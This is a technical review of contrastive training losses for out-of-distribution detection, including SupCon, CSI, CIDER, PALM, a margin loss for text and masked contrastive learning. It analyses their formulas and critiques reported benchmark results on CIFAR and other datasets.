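SupCon pulls the spotted dog toward the query, whereas SimCLR pushes it away. SupCon also pushes the query away from the other view of the same dog, because that view's share is well above its target of one third. The loss falls as all three dog views become equally similar to the query. It therefore penalises the network for making the two views of the black dog more similar to each other than to the views of the spotted dog.

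*OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues, 2023) averages the logarithms as above, but Tack and colleagues print a version that adds up the matching exponentials before taking the logarithm. In that version, no matching view repels the query, and one close match can bring the loss close to zero. The three dog views in the example already hold 94.5% of the softmax between them, so the loss does little to pull the spotted dog closer.

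SupCon trains an encoder and a projection head, but neither outputs a class. To classify images, Tack and colleagues then train a linear layer on the encoder's features. Seifi and colleagues instead learn one prototype per class, a vector of length 1 in feature space, and assign each image to the class with the nearest prototype.

### The optimum is class collapse

Suppose a query has $m$ matching views with an average similarity of $\bar s_P$, and $n$ other views with an average similarity of $\bar s_N$. Because the exponential function is convex, the SupCon loss satisfies

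$$\ell_i \;\geq\; \log\left(m + n\, e^{(\bar s_N - \bar s_P)/\tau}\right),$$

with equality when the matching similarities are all equal and so are the others. The only way to lower this bound is to widen the gap between $\bar s_P$ and $\bar s_N$. The highest possible $\bar s_P$ is 1, which requires every view of a class to sit at the same point. If $C$ classes are equally common in the batch, the lowest possible average similarity between classes is then $-1/(C-1)$, because the sum of all the vectors can't have a negative squared length. Spreading a class out would lower $\bar s_P$ and also raise this minimum for $\bar s_N$, so it makes the loss worse on both counts.

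At the optimum, each class is therefore a single point, and the points are as far apart as they can be with equal angles between them. In the four-image batch, the dogs are at one point and the ships are at the opposite one. The loss for the query drops from 1.63 to about 1.10, the logarithm of 3. It can't go lower because the softmax probability is split among three matching views.

This is the geometry of neural collapse, which cross-entropy training also approaches. In principle, though, SupCon penalizes within-class variation more than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy doesn't directly constrain most directions of feature space, so a difference between two dogs in those directions doesn't add to the loss. Under SupCon, any difference in the direction of their $z$ vectors lowers their similarity and increases the loss.

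Real networks stop well short of this optimum. The loss also acts on $z$, while many detectors use the features $h$ before the projection head, which may keep more. In Keshtmand and colleagues' tests, SupCon features usually varied in more directions than cross-entropy features. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, measured the angles on CIFAR-10 test images. Their own method, CIDER, keeps the classes compact and adds a penalty on class centres that lie close together. The last two columns give how much further OOD images lie from the nearest class centre than ID images do:

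| Training loss | Between class centres | Image to its own class centre | Extra distance, five OOD sets | Extra distance, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 7.1° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 23.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 31.4° |

For ten classes, the largest possible average angle between centres is 96.4°, and complete collapse would reduce the angle to the class centre to 0°. SupCon tightened the classes by only about two degrees compared with cross-entropy, but OOD images lay 18 degrees further out, so tighter classes can't account for much of that increase.

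Ming and colleagues emphasise the empty space between classes. A fox resembles both a cat and a dog, so its features are likely to fall between the two clusters. If the cluster centres are 67.2° apart, an input halfway between them is 33.6° from each, only about nine degrees further than a typical familiar image. If they are 87.5° apart, it is 43.8° from each, more than 22 degrees further than a typical image. Wider separation therefore helps detect a new class that falls between known ones, but not a new kind of dog that lands inside the dog cluster.

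### Rotations as extra classes

Splitting each class into smaller groups can keep some of the variation inside it. Tack and colleagues do this in the labelled version of CSI, which keeps the four orientations of each image and gives each one a joint label such as "dog, 90°". Two images match only if they share both class and orientation, so an upright dog doesn't match an upside-down one. The ten CIFAR-10 classes become 40 groups, and the optimum has four points per class instead of one.

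Tack and colleagues compared the losses on ResNet-18, using a linear classifier's maximum softmax probability as the OOD score. The slower version in the last row averages the logits over the four orientations:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| SupCon | 93.8% | 97.3% | 88.6% |
| CSI with labels | 94.8% | 96.5% | 90.5% |
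| CSI with labels, four orientations | 96.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% |

SupCon's gain was much larger on house numbers than on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet-30, a set of photographs in 30 classes, SupCon scored below cross-entropy on five of the eight OOD sets, including those of birds, dogs and pets. Labelled CSI beat both on all eight, even without averaging over orientations. On birds it reached 93.4%, compared with 86.3% for SupCon and 88.0% for cross-entropy.

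Orientation has little to do with whether a bird is familiar. Perhaps the network has to keep more detail about shape to tell which way up an object is, and some of this detail also helps detect unfamiliar objects. The gain is limited to information related to the chosen transformation. For example, the loss still pulls together two upright dogs with different coats because they remain a matching pair.

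On ImageNet-30, labels helped most where the label-free version of CSI was weak. AUROC on Places365 scenes rose from 78.3% without labels to 94.0% with labels and four orientations, while on food photographs it stayed about the same, at 89.2% and 88.9%. The two versions differ in how they score anomalies as well as in training, so labels may not account for all of the improvement on scenes.

### One centre per class, or several

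CIDER replaces the comparison between pairs of images with a comparison between images and class prototypes. The prototype $\mu_c$ is a running average of the $z$ vectors of class $c$, scaled to length 1. For an image with label $y$, the first part of the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{comp}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z^\top \mu_y/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(z^\top \mu_c/\tau)}.$$

This is cross-entropy with class averages in place of learned weight vectors, no biases, and every vector scaled to length 1. The second part has no counterpart in cross-entropy:

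$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)\right).$$

The dispersion loss penalises class prototypes that point in similar directions. At the temperature of 0.1 that Ming and colleagues used, a pair of prototypes with a cosine of 0.5 contributes 148 to the inner sum, while a pair at right angles contributes 1. The loss therefore acts almost entirely to separate the classes that are easiest to confuse.

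Ming and colleagues call this dispersion key to strong OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and five OOD sets, adding it raised average AUROC from 85.67% to 87.67%, while classification accuracy barely changed. But the gain came from LSUN, a set of scenes, where AUROC rose from 85.75% to 96.33%. The average over the other four sets fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%, and AUROC on Places365, also a set of scenes, fell from 79.63% to 73.43%. Dispersion alone gave only 2% accuracy and an AUROC of 54%, since nothing then ties images to their own classes.

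A single prototype fits a varied class badly. Suppose the dogs fall into two groups 60° apart. The prototype sits midway, 30° from both, so an OOD input 25° from it would look more typical than any real dog. If each group had its own prototype, and the input lay at right angles to the line between them, it would be about 38° from both. Dogs within a few degrees of their own prototype would then look clearly more familiar than the input.

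*Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called PALM, which gives each class six prototypes for this reason. For each training image, PALM computes weights $w_k$ that are larger for nearby prototypes of the image's class, and sets the smallest of the six weights to zero. The softmax term for a class is a weighted sum over its prototypes, $\sum_k w_k \exp(z^\top p_k/\tau)$. Training can therefore lower an image's loss by moving its embedding towards the part of the class that the image already resembles.

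However, PALM has a second term that pulls the prototypes of one class towards each other and away from those of other classes. If all six dog prototypes merged, this term would improve, and the first term would reduce to something like CIDER's compactness loss. So PALM allows within-class variation but doesn't reward it. But Lu and colleagues report that detection was worse with a single prototype per class than with several, which suggests that allowing this variation is useful in practice.

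These are the averages over SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures, with ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Score | Reported by | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | Ming and colleagues | 80.15% | 79.53% |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | Ming and colleagues | 70.72% | 82.55% |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis | Ming and colleagues | 67.16% | 85.90% |
| SupCon | Nearest neighbour | Ming and colleagues | 60.22% | 86.14% |
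| CIDER | Nearest neighbour | Ming and colleagues | 46.89% | 87.67% |
| CIDER | Nearest neighbour | Lu and colleagues | 40.85% | 89.34% |
| PALM | Nearest neighbour | Lu and colleagues | 30.23% | 92.09% |
| PALM | Mahalanobis | Lu and colleagues | 28.02% | 93.82% |

The ranking is clear, but the sizes of the gaps are not. The two papers' average FPR95 figures for CIDER differ by six points, and their figures for individual datasets differ by much more. On iSUN, another set of scenes, Ming and colleagues report 71.68% and Lu and colleagues report 45.97%. Lu and colleagues also trained PALM without labels. Its average FPR95 was 43.37%, which is between the two averages for CIDER with labels, so the design of the loss matters more than the labels on this test.

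All the networks in the table trained with labels from the start, so they show what features each loss builds but not whether it preserves contrastive features that a network already has. Ming and colleagues came closer to testing this when they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes for ten epochs, with the first three of its four blocks frozen. CIDER detected OOD images better than SupCon on all four test sets, but this comparison doesn't show whether either network detected them better than it had before fine-tuning.

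### A margin loss for text

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* fine-tunes a pre-trained model, RoBERTa-large, with contrastive losses. Cropping and recolouring have no simple equivalent for text, so matching pairs come from the labels alone. The paper tests SupCon and a new margin-based loss, adding each to cross-entropy and weighting it twice as heavily as the cross-entropy term.

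The margin loss works on distances between unscaled features. Let $P(i)$ be the texts in a batch of $M$ that share text $i$'s label, $N(i)$ the texts with other labels, and $d$ the number of feature dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)}\lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)}\max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\right)\right].$$

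The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If $\xi$ is 4, two texts from different classes at a squared distance of 3 add 1 to the sum before averaging, and two at a squared distance of 5 add nothing. The penalty is zero only when every pair from different classes is at least as far apart as the most distant pair from the same class.

The margin loss has a trivial solution in which every text has the same features, so all the distances, the margin and the loss are zero. Cross-entropy rules this out because it can't fall far unless the classes are separable. The margin loss can therefore supplement cross-entropy but not replace it. SupCon doesn't have this trivial solution, because its loss is high when the encoder maps every text to the same point.

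The paper trained on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), questions sorted by the type of answer, and newsgroup posts, and used texts from other tasks as OOD inputs. These are FPR95 values with the Mahalanobis score:

| Training | Average of four ID datasets | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.3% | 18.3% | 7.3% |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 10.5% | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss | 1.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

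SupCon made detection worse here. The paper attributes this to SupCon's gradient, which almost vanishes once matching texts are clearly more similar than the others, so the classes stop moving apart. A margin loss based on cosine similarity still reached 3.0%, so the choice of distance isn't the reason. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of cross-entropy for both losses on every dataset.

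These error rates are low partly because texts from another task are easy to detect, as they differ in subject, style and often length. When the paper held out one class of a dataset and treated it as OOD, the margin loss helped little. On 20 Newsgroups, AUROC with the Mahalanobis score rose from 77.2% to 78.5%. On the questions, AUROC rose by about a point, but FPR95 worsened from 56.1% to 61.3%. The paper also excludes SST-2 and IMDB as OOD data for each other because they share the same labels. Chen and colleagues saw fine-tuning do the most damage on that pair, so these results can't show whether the margin loss would prevent it.

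### Adding outliers to the loss

If some OOD examples are available, a contrastive loss can push them away directly. But when Tack and colleagues added outside images to their loss, detection got worse. They attribute this to the loss also separating the outliers from one another, an extra task that doesn't help detection.

Seifi and colleagues avoid this by never comparing two outliers. Their OPSupCon method starts from a network trained with SupCon, then fine-tunes it with three extra terms. One pulls each familiar image towards its class prototype. The other two push outliers away from familiar images and from the prototypes. For a single outlier $o$, the term that acts on the projection head's output is

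$$\ell_{\mathrm{out}}(o) = \log \sum_{j} \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_o, z_j)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the familiar images in the batch. The training objective averages this term over the outliers. It is the repulsive half of the contrastive loss with nothing on the attractive side. An outlier can go anywhere as long as it moves away from the familiar images, and the exponential concentrates the push on the closest ones.

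The outliers were either real photographs of textures or synthetic features. To make a synthetic outlier, Seifi and colleagues take an image's features $f_i$, find the most similar features $f_j$ from another class, and mix them as $\lambda f_i + (1-\lambda) f_j$. They draw $\lambda$ from a bell curve centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so most mixtures fall between two neighbouring classes. A few have $\lambda$ close to 1, which makes them nearly identical to a real image's features, but the loss still treats them as outliers.

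With ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, average FPR95 over ten OOD sets was 23.02% for cross-entropy and 14.49% for SupCon with prototypes. Adding real outliers to SupCon lowered it to 12.01%, and adding synthetic ones instead lowered it to 13.52%. Most of the improvement therefore came without outliers. The real outliers were texture photographs from one of the ten test sets. Without that set, the averages are about 14.5% for SupCon with prototypes, 12.8% with real outliers and 13.1% with synthetic ones, so real outliers have almost no advantage over the synthetic ones, which are mixtures that need no extra data.

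The averages hide a failure when CIFAR-100 is the ID data:

| Training | Average AUROC, ten OOD sets | MNIST | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.36% | 75.01% | 80.56% | 79.16% |
| SupCon with prototypes | 86.10% | 94.24% | 81.09% | 73.12% |
| With real outliers | 87.89% | 94.38% | 82.67% | 71.01% |
| With synthetic outliers | 87.53% | 94.37% | 82.12% | 73.11% |

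SupCon with prototypes was far better than cross-entropy on handwritten digits, slightly better on TinyImageNet, and six points worse on CIFAR-10. Outliers did not fix the CIFAR-10 result, and real textures made it worse. Textures probably do little to help predict where a new kind of animal or vehicle will fall among a hundred known classes.

### What each loss rewards that cross-entropy does not

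| Loss | Additional reward | Differences within a class |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | Equal similarity among all images of a class | Penalised |
| CSI with labels | Distance between orientations of one class | Rewarded for orientation, otherwise penalised |
| Margin loss | Classes further apart than they are wide | Penalised |
| CIDER | Wide angles between class centres | Penalised |
| PALM | Closeness to some of several class centres | Allowed |
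| OPSupCon | Distance from real or synthetic outliers | Penalised |

Most of these rewards concern the space around and between the classes, which explains why the losses do well on new classes from unrelated datasets and why the gains shrink or vanish when a new class closely resembles a known one. Only labelled CSI rewards the network for telling apart images that share a label, and only by their orientation. None of the losses directly rewards keeping the information about coat, background or writing style that label-free pre-training preserved.

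The experiments, all published between 2020 and 2024, don't measure how much this matters for non-semantic shift. They use inputs from other datasets or held-out classes as OOD examples, and none includes a case like the cartoon dog. A network that collapsed every dog to one point could do well on all these benchmarks and still be unable to distinguish the cartoon from a photograph. Masked contrastive learning changes this part of the loss by keeping a weak repulsion between images of the same class.

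## Masked contrastive learning: weak repulsion within a class

Cho and colleagues accept that the network needs labels, but object to adding them afterwards with cross-entropy, which discards what made each image distinct. They instead put the labels into the contrastive loss from the start, so no later cross-entropy stage is needed. SupCon does this too, but they argue that it makes images of the same class too similar. They designed masked contrastive learning (MCL) to group images tightly by class while keeping those within a class distinguishable.

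### The class-conditional mask

SimCLR multiplies every similarity by $1/\tau$ before taking the exponential. At the temperature of 0.2 that Cho and colleagues use, this means multiplying by 5. In MCL, the multiplier depends on the labels:

$$m_{ik} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if views } i \text{ and } k \text{ have the same label} \\ 1/\tau & \text{if their labels differ.}\end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.05. For a query view $i$ and its partner $j$ from the same image, the loss is

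$$\ell_{\mathrm{mask}}(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(m_{ik}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k))}.$$

A view with a similarity of 0.5 to the query adds $\exp(2.5)$, about 12.2, to SimCLR's denominator. In MCL, it adds the same amount if its label differs from the query's, but only $\exp(0.025)$, about 1.03, if the labels match.

The difference in repulsion is much larger than the difference between these numbers, because differentiating the loss puts the multiplier in front of the exponential. Repulsion is proportional to 5 × 12.2, or 60.9, for a view of another class and to 0.05 × 1.03, or 0.051, for a view of the same class, which makes the first about 1,200 times as strong. A same-class view adds between 0.95 and 1.05 to the denominator wherever it lies, so its position hardly affects this loss.

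### The partner view in the denominator

In the printed formula, the partner view has the same label as the query, so its multiplier is 5 in the numerator but 0.05 in the denominator. The fraction is therefore not a share of a total, and it can exceed 1.

The earlier batch of eight views shows the effect. The query is the black dog, and its similarity is 0.9 to its partner, 0.5 to the spotted dog and 0.1 to the ships. The numerator is 90.0 and the denominator is 9.69, so the "probability" is 9.29 and the loss is −2.23. If the partner kept its multiplier of 5 in the denominator, the fraction would be an ordinary share of 0.91.

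The next table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the similarity of one view. Negative numbers again mean attraction:

| Other view | SimCLR | Mask as printed | Mask, partner multiplied by 5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same black dog | −1.28 | −4.99 | −0.44 |
| Spotted dog | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Ship | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Both versions of the mask almost remove the push between the two dogs. They differ once the network has matched the two views of the black dog. In the printed version, the pull between those views stays near its maximum, and the push from the ships is ten times as strong as in the other version.

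The oddity matters much less in a full batch, which has 2,046 views besides the query and its partner. If those views lie at right angles to the query and the partner matches it perfectly, the printed fraction is about 0.07, far below 1. The pull on the partner is 5.00 in the printed version and 4.66 in the conventional one, and the other forces differ by about 7%. The code that Cho and colleagues released would show which version they used, but the choice probably had little effect on their results.

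### Stochastic positive attraction

Under the mask alone, nothing directly pulls different images of one class together. They gather only because the other classes push them into the same region. Cho and colleagues found that these clusters were too scattered, so they added stochastic positive attraction (SPA), which draws each query towards a randomly chosen view of another image in its class. With $B_i$ as the set of such views, the second loss is

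$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPA}}(i) = -\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{r \in B_i}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_r)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(m_{ik}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k))},$$

where $k$ runs over the views of all other images. The full objective is the average mask loss plus $\lambda$ times the average SPA loss, with $\lambda = 1$.

The formula averages over every view in $B_i$, so over many random draws it attracts each query to its whole class, as SupCon does. Yet Cho and colleagues explain MCL's advantage partly by SupCon's attraction to all same-class views. They also say SupCon has no repulsion within a class, but their formula for it includes every same-class view in the denominator with a multiplier of 5. MCL's repulsion within a class is therefore weaker than SupCon's.

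The two losses differ more clearly in how they treat an image's own second view. SupCon penalizes making two views of the black dog more similar to each other than to the spotted dog, and MCL doesn't. In a full batch with the rotation task described below, MCL pulls the query towards its own second view about 50 times as strongly as towards any one other member of its class. Differences between dogs may therefore survive longer during training, even if the loss doesn't reward them in the end.

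### Two limits on the same-class factor

Cho and colleagues derive two limits on $\alpha$. Let $q_r$ be the share of the SPA denominator that belongs to a same-class view $r$:

$$q_r = \frac{\exp(\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_r))}{\sum_k \exp(m_{ik}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k))}.$$

The derivative of the SPA loss with respect to that view's similarity is

$$\alpha\, q_r - \frac{1}{\tau |B_i|}.$$

SPA attracts the view if this number is negative. Since $q_r$ is below 1, this is always the case when $\alpha < 1/(\tau|B_i|)$. With the rotation task, the batch's 2,048 views fall into 40 groups of about 51.2 views each, so the limit is 1/(0.2 × 51.2), or 0.098.

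The other limit concerns the whole objective. Adding the mask loss gives

$$\alpha\,(q'_r + \lambda q_r) - \frac{\lambda}{\tau|B_i|},$$

where $q'_r$ is the view's share of the mask loss's denominator. If the total is negative, same-class views attract on balance, and Cho and colleagues warn that they will all converge on the centre of their cluster. Replacing both shares with 1 and $|B_i|$ with its largest possible value, 2,046, shows that the total must be negative if

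$$\alpha < \frac{\lambda}{\tau(1+\lambda)\,2046} = 0.0012.$$

They chose 0.05 because it lies between the two limits. When deriving these limits, they mistakenly used the printed fraction, which has a multiplier of 5 in its numerator, in place of the $q_r$ in the derivative. This mistake doesn't change the limits, because they replace the quantity with 1.

Both limits are stricter than necessary, because one view among 2,048 cannot have a share near 1. If the other views lie roughly at right angles to the query, the share is about 1/2,046. The denominator includes all $|B_i|$ same-class views, whose terms lie between $e^{-\alpha}$ and $e^{\alpha}$, so the share $q_r$ can't exceed $e^{2\alpha}/|B_i|$. SPA therefore attracts whenever $\alpha e^{2\alpha} < 1/\tau$, which holds for any $\alpha$ up to about 0.87, roughly nine times the stated limit of 0.098.

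A more serious problem is that the lower limit guarantees attraction below 0.0012 but doesn't guarantee repulsion above it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the two repulsive terms add up to at most 0.0022, and to about 0.00005 with typical shares, while the attractive term is 0.098. Same-class views therefore attract each other overall, which Cho and colleagues meant to avoid.

The earlier argument about SupCon then applies to MCL too. If the groups are equally common and the output has enough dimensions, the best solution maps all members of each group to a single point. The repulsion within a class typically cancels only about 0.05% of the attraction, so it can't prevent class collapse.

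Real training stops before that point, so the members of a class may well remain distinct. Cho and colleagues' evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing designed to keep similar points close together. MCL's classes form denser and better separated clusters in the plot than SimCLR's or SupCon's. But such plots distort distances, and Cho and colleagues report no measurement of within-class variation.

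### Rotation and the Mahalanobis score

MCL also learns to recognise rotation, for which it needs no extra layer. Each training image has one of four orientations, and the mask gets a middle value, $\beta = 2.5$:

| Relation to the query | Multiplier | Term at similarity 0.5 | Multiplier × term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, same orientation | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| Same class, different orientation | 2.5 | 3.49 | 8.73 |
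| Different class | 5 | 12.18 | 60.9 |

Images of an upright dog and an upside-down dog repel each other, but less than images of a dog and a ship do. CIFAR-10 therefore produces ten large clusters, each containing four smaller ones. Setting $\beta$ to 5 would produce 40 clusters at the same level. Cho and colleagues report that this choice changes the arrangement of the clusters but does not significantly affect performance. They rejected flips and shifts as extra tasks because the random alterations already include flipping and cropping, so the network would have to learn both to ignore flips and to recognise them.

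Since MCL has no classification layer, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class decides both the label and whether to accept it.

These distances use the projection head's output $z$, which SimCLR discards after training. Without test-time rotations, $z$ gave 94.03% accuracy and an AUROC of 91.12% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The encoder's features $h$ gave almost the same AUROC, 91.00%, but only 90.04% accuracy. The advantage of $z$ makes sense because training applies the labels to $z$ directly and affects $h$ only through the head.

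### Self-ensemble inference

The rotation task makes self-ensemble inference (SEI) possible, which rotates a test image to all four angles and compares each copy with the training images rotated to the same angle. An upside-down test image, for example, is compared with upside-down dogs, ships and so on. A larger version adds a mirror image at each angle, so the network runs eight times per image.

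Cho and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores:

| Combination | Copies | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.03% | 91.12% | 48.16% |
| Average | 4 | 94.68% | 93.20% | 38.24% |
| Highest score | 4 | 95.97% | 92.30% | 40.26% |
| Weighted average | 4 | 96.12% | 93.29% | 37.06% |
| Average | 8 | 94.74% | 93.37% | 36.23% |
| Highest score | 8 | 96.40% | 92.00% | 40.01% |
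| Weighted average | 8 | 96.43% | 94.06% | 32.67% |

Averaging the scores across orientations mostly helps detection, while taking the highest score mostly helps accuracy. With the highest score, any image, familiar or not, can get a confident label by looking typical in just one orientation, so this score is less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images.

The weighted average does well on both measures. It gives more weight to orientations in which the image looks less familiar, although Cho and colleagues describe the weights as penalising exceptionally low scores. The weight for each orientation is the inverse of the sum of the inverse scores. Suppose a two-class network places one copy of an image at distances of 10 and 100 from the classes, and another copy at 50 and 100. The weights are proportional to 1/(1/10 + 1/100), or 9.1, and 1/(1/50 + 1/100), or 33.3, so the less familiar copy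 gets almost four times the weight. This may help to explain the low FPR95, since an image then has to look typical in every orientation to be rated as normal.

SEI works only if the network was trained on rotated images. Without that training, the eight-copy weighted average reduced AUROC from 90.49% to 71.17% and accuracy from 94.35% to 83.96%. Training on rotated images without rotation labels gave an AUROC of 90.07%, which SEI raised to 92.08%, so most of SEI's gain remained without the labels.

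### How much each part contributes

The main ablation removes parts of the method one at a time. All the networks are ResNet-34s, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 93.61% | 86.40% |
| SimCLR, then cross-entropy | 93.88% | 87.56% |
| SimCLR, then cross-entropy and SimCLR jointly | 93.91% | 88.51% |
| Mask alone | 91.41% | 85.03% |
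| Mask and SPA | 94.35% | 89.49% or 90.49% |
| Full MCL, with rotation | 94.03% | 91.12% |
| Full MCL, then cross-entropy | 94.22% | 88.89% |
| Full MCL with SEI | 96.43% | 94.06% |

The mask alone did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on both measures, so weak repulsion within a class isn't enough. SPA, the part most like SupCon, made the largest difference. There is no row with SPA and $\alpha$ set to zero, so we can't tell whether the weak repulsion contributes anything. The calculation above suggests that removing it would hardly matter.

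The ablation table gives an AUROC of 89.49% for the network with the mask and SPA, but the tables on test-time rotations and additional measures give 90.49% for what appears to be the same network. The version that Cho and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference also contains both figures. One is probably a misprint. Rotation training added 1.63 points if the lower figure is correct, but only 0.63 if the higher one is.

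SEI added another 2.94 points, or 38% of the total improvement over cross-entropy. SEI can also be used without contrastive learning. Cho and colleagues applied it to a cross-entropy classifier with an additional rotation-prediction loss. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) introduced that method and reported an average AUROC gain of 4.8% from the rotation loss on a CIFAR-10 classifier scored by maximum softmax probability.

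The following comparison, again on ResNet-34, uses corrected versions of the LSUN and ImageNet images, because careless resizing had left visible artefacts in the originals:

| Training and score | Accuracy | SVHN | LSUN | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, maximum softmax probability | 93.6% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 94.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 88.2% |
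| Cross-entropy with rotation loss | 94.3% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Cross-entropy with rotation loss, SEI | 95.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| MCL, SEI | 96.4% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

On CIFAR-100, a cross-entropy network with a rotation loss reached 90.7%, 0.4 points below MCL without SEI. When both used SEI, MCL led by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one point on each of the other sets. MCL was the best method on every set, even slightly ahead of a detector trained with extra OOD images, which scored 93.3% on CIFAR-100. But adding the rotation loss nearly closed the gap, so the results don't support blaming cross-entropy alone for weak detection.

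The choice of settings may also have favoured MCL. Cho and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$, or more random same-class views per query, improved accuracy but lowered AUROC, which is evidence that stronger attraction within a class can harm detection. But they chose the settings that gave the best AUROC, and do not mention using separate OOD images to choose them. If they used the test sets, the reported figures are somewhat too high.

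Even the best version, with an FPR95 of 32.67%, wrongly accepts about a third of the CIFAR-100 images. The network's confident mistakes tend to involve closely related classes, such as labelling a bear as a dog, a lion as a cat or a streetcar as a truck. For many of these images, the nearest training examples also looked similar. The network confused similar classes on some familiar images too, such as labelling cats as dogs.

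### The comparison with SupCon

Cho and colleagues compare MCL directly with SupCon on the smaller ResNet-18. Adding the labelled version of CSI, which also learns rotations, makes the comparison more informative:

| Training | Accuracy | SVHN | LSUN | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 93.8% | 97.3% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| CSI with labels | 94.8% | 96.5% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
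| MCL | 93.1% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| CSI with labels, four orientations | 96.1% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| MCL, SEI | 95.9% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 93.1% |

MCL was slightly less accurate than SupCon but detected every OOD set better, including CIFAR-100 by 2.2 points. Cho and colleagues attribute the better detection to the weak repulsion between examples of the same class. They compare it to label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by training a classifier towards slightly less than complete certainty.

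The rotation task is a simpler explanation for much of MCL's lead over SupCon. SupCon had no rotation task, and the MCL network presumably did, since the SEI result below requires one. Labelled CSI did have one, and MCL led it by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, though by 1.7 on LSUN and 1.2 on ImageNet.

The anomaly scores also differ. The SupCon and CSI figures match those of Tack and colleagues, who used the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier, while MCL uses the Mahalanobis distance. In Keshtmand and colleagues' experiments, SupCon with a class-wise Mahalanobis distance reached 90.2% on the same pair of datasets, though with the larger ResNet-50. A fair test of the mask would train SupCon and MCL with the same rotations and network, and use the same anomaly score for both.

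### What fine-tuning removed

The paper's clearest evidence that fine-tuning can harm detection comes from MCL itself. Cho and colleagues added a classification layer to the trained network and continued training with cross-entropy for 100 epochs. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.03% to 94.22%, while AUROC fell from 91.12% to 88.89% and FPR95 rose from 48.16% to 62.84%. If the OOD set is the usual 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the detector wrongly accepted almost 1,500 more of them after fine-tuning.

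Part of this change may come from a change of score. Before fine-tuning, MCL has no logits, so it can only use a score that doesn't need them, such as the Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning, Cho and colleagues could have used either that distance or the maximum softmax probability, and they don't state which. The cross-entropy row of the ablation matches their maximum softmax probability baseline, so the fine-tuned rows may use that score too.

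If so, the comparison changes both the features and the score. On networks trained with cross-entropy, the Mahalanobis method reached 88.2% against CIFAR-100 and the maximum softmax probability reached 86.4%. That 1.8-point gap is nearly as large as MCL's 2.2-point drop, although the two cross-entropy results come from networks with slightly different accuracy.

The original claim was about features learned without labels, but MCL's features had already been trained with labels. A direct test needs SimCLR's AUROC before and after cross-entropy training, and the tables include only the AUROC after, 87.56%. This is 1.16 points higher than cross-entropy from scratch, so fine-tuning probably didn't remove everything that pre-training had contributed. Joint training with the SimCLR loss raised AUROC to 88.51%, which is consistent with cross-entropy doing some damage and the contrastive loss limiting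 it.

Results from other papers suggest very different starting points. Sehwag and colleagues' label-free SimCLR detector reached 89.5% with ResNet-18 and 90.6% with ResNet-50, so fine-tuning from there to 87.56% would lose two or three points. But Keshtmand and colleagues' MoCo detector, which like MCL used a class-wise Mahalanobis distance on the output the loss acts on, reached only 78.4%. Fine-tuning from there would gain about nine points.

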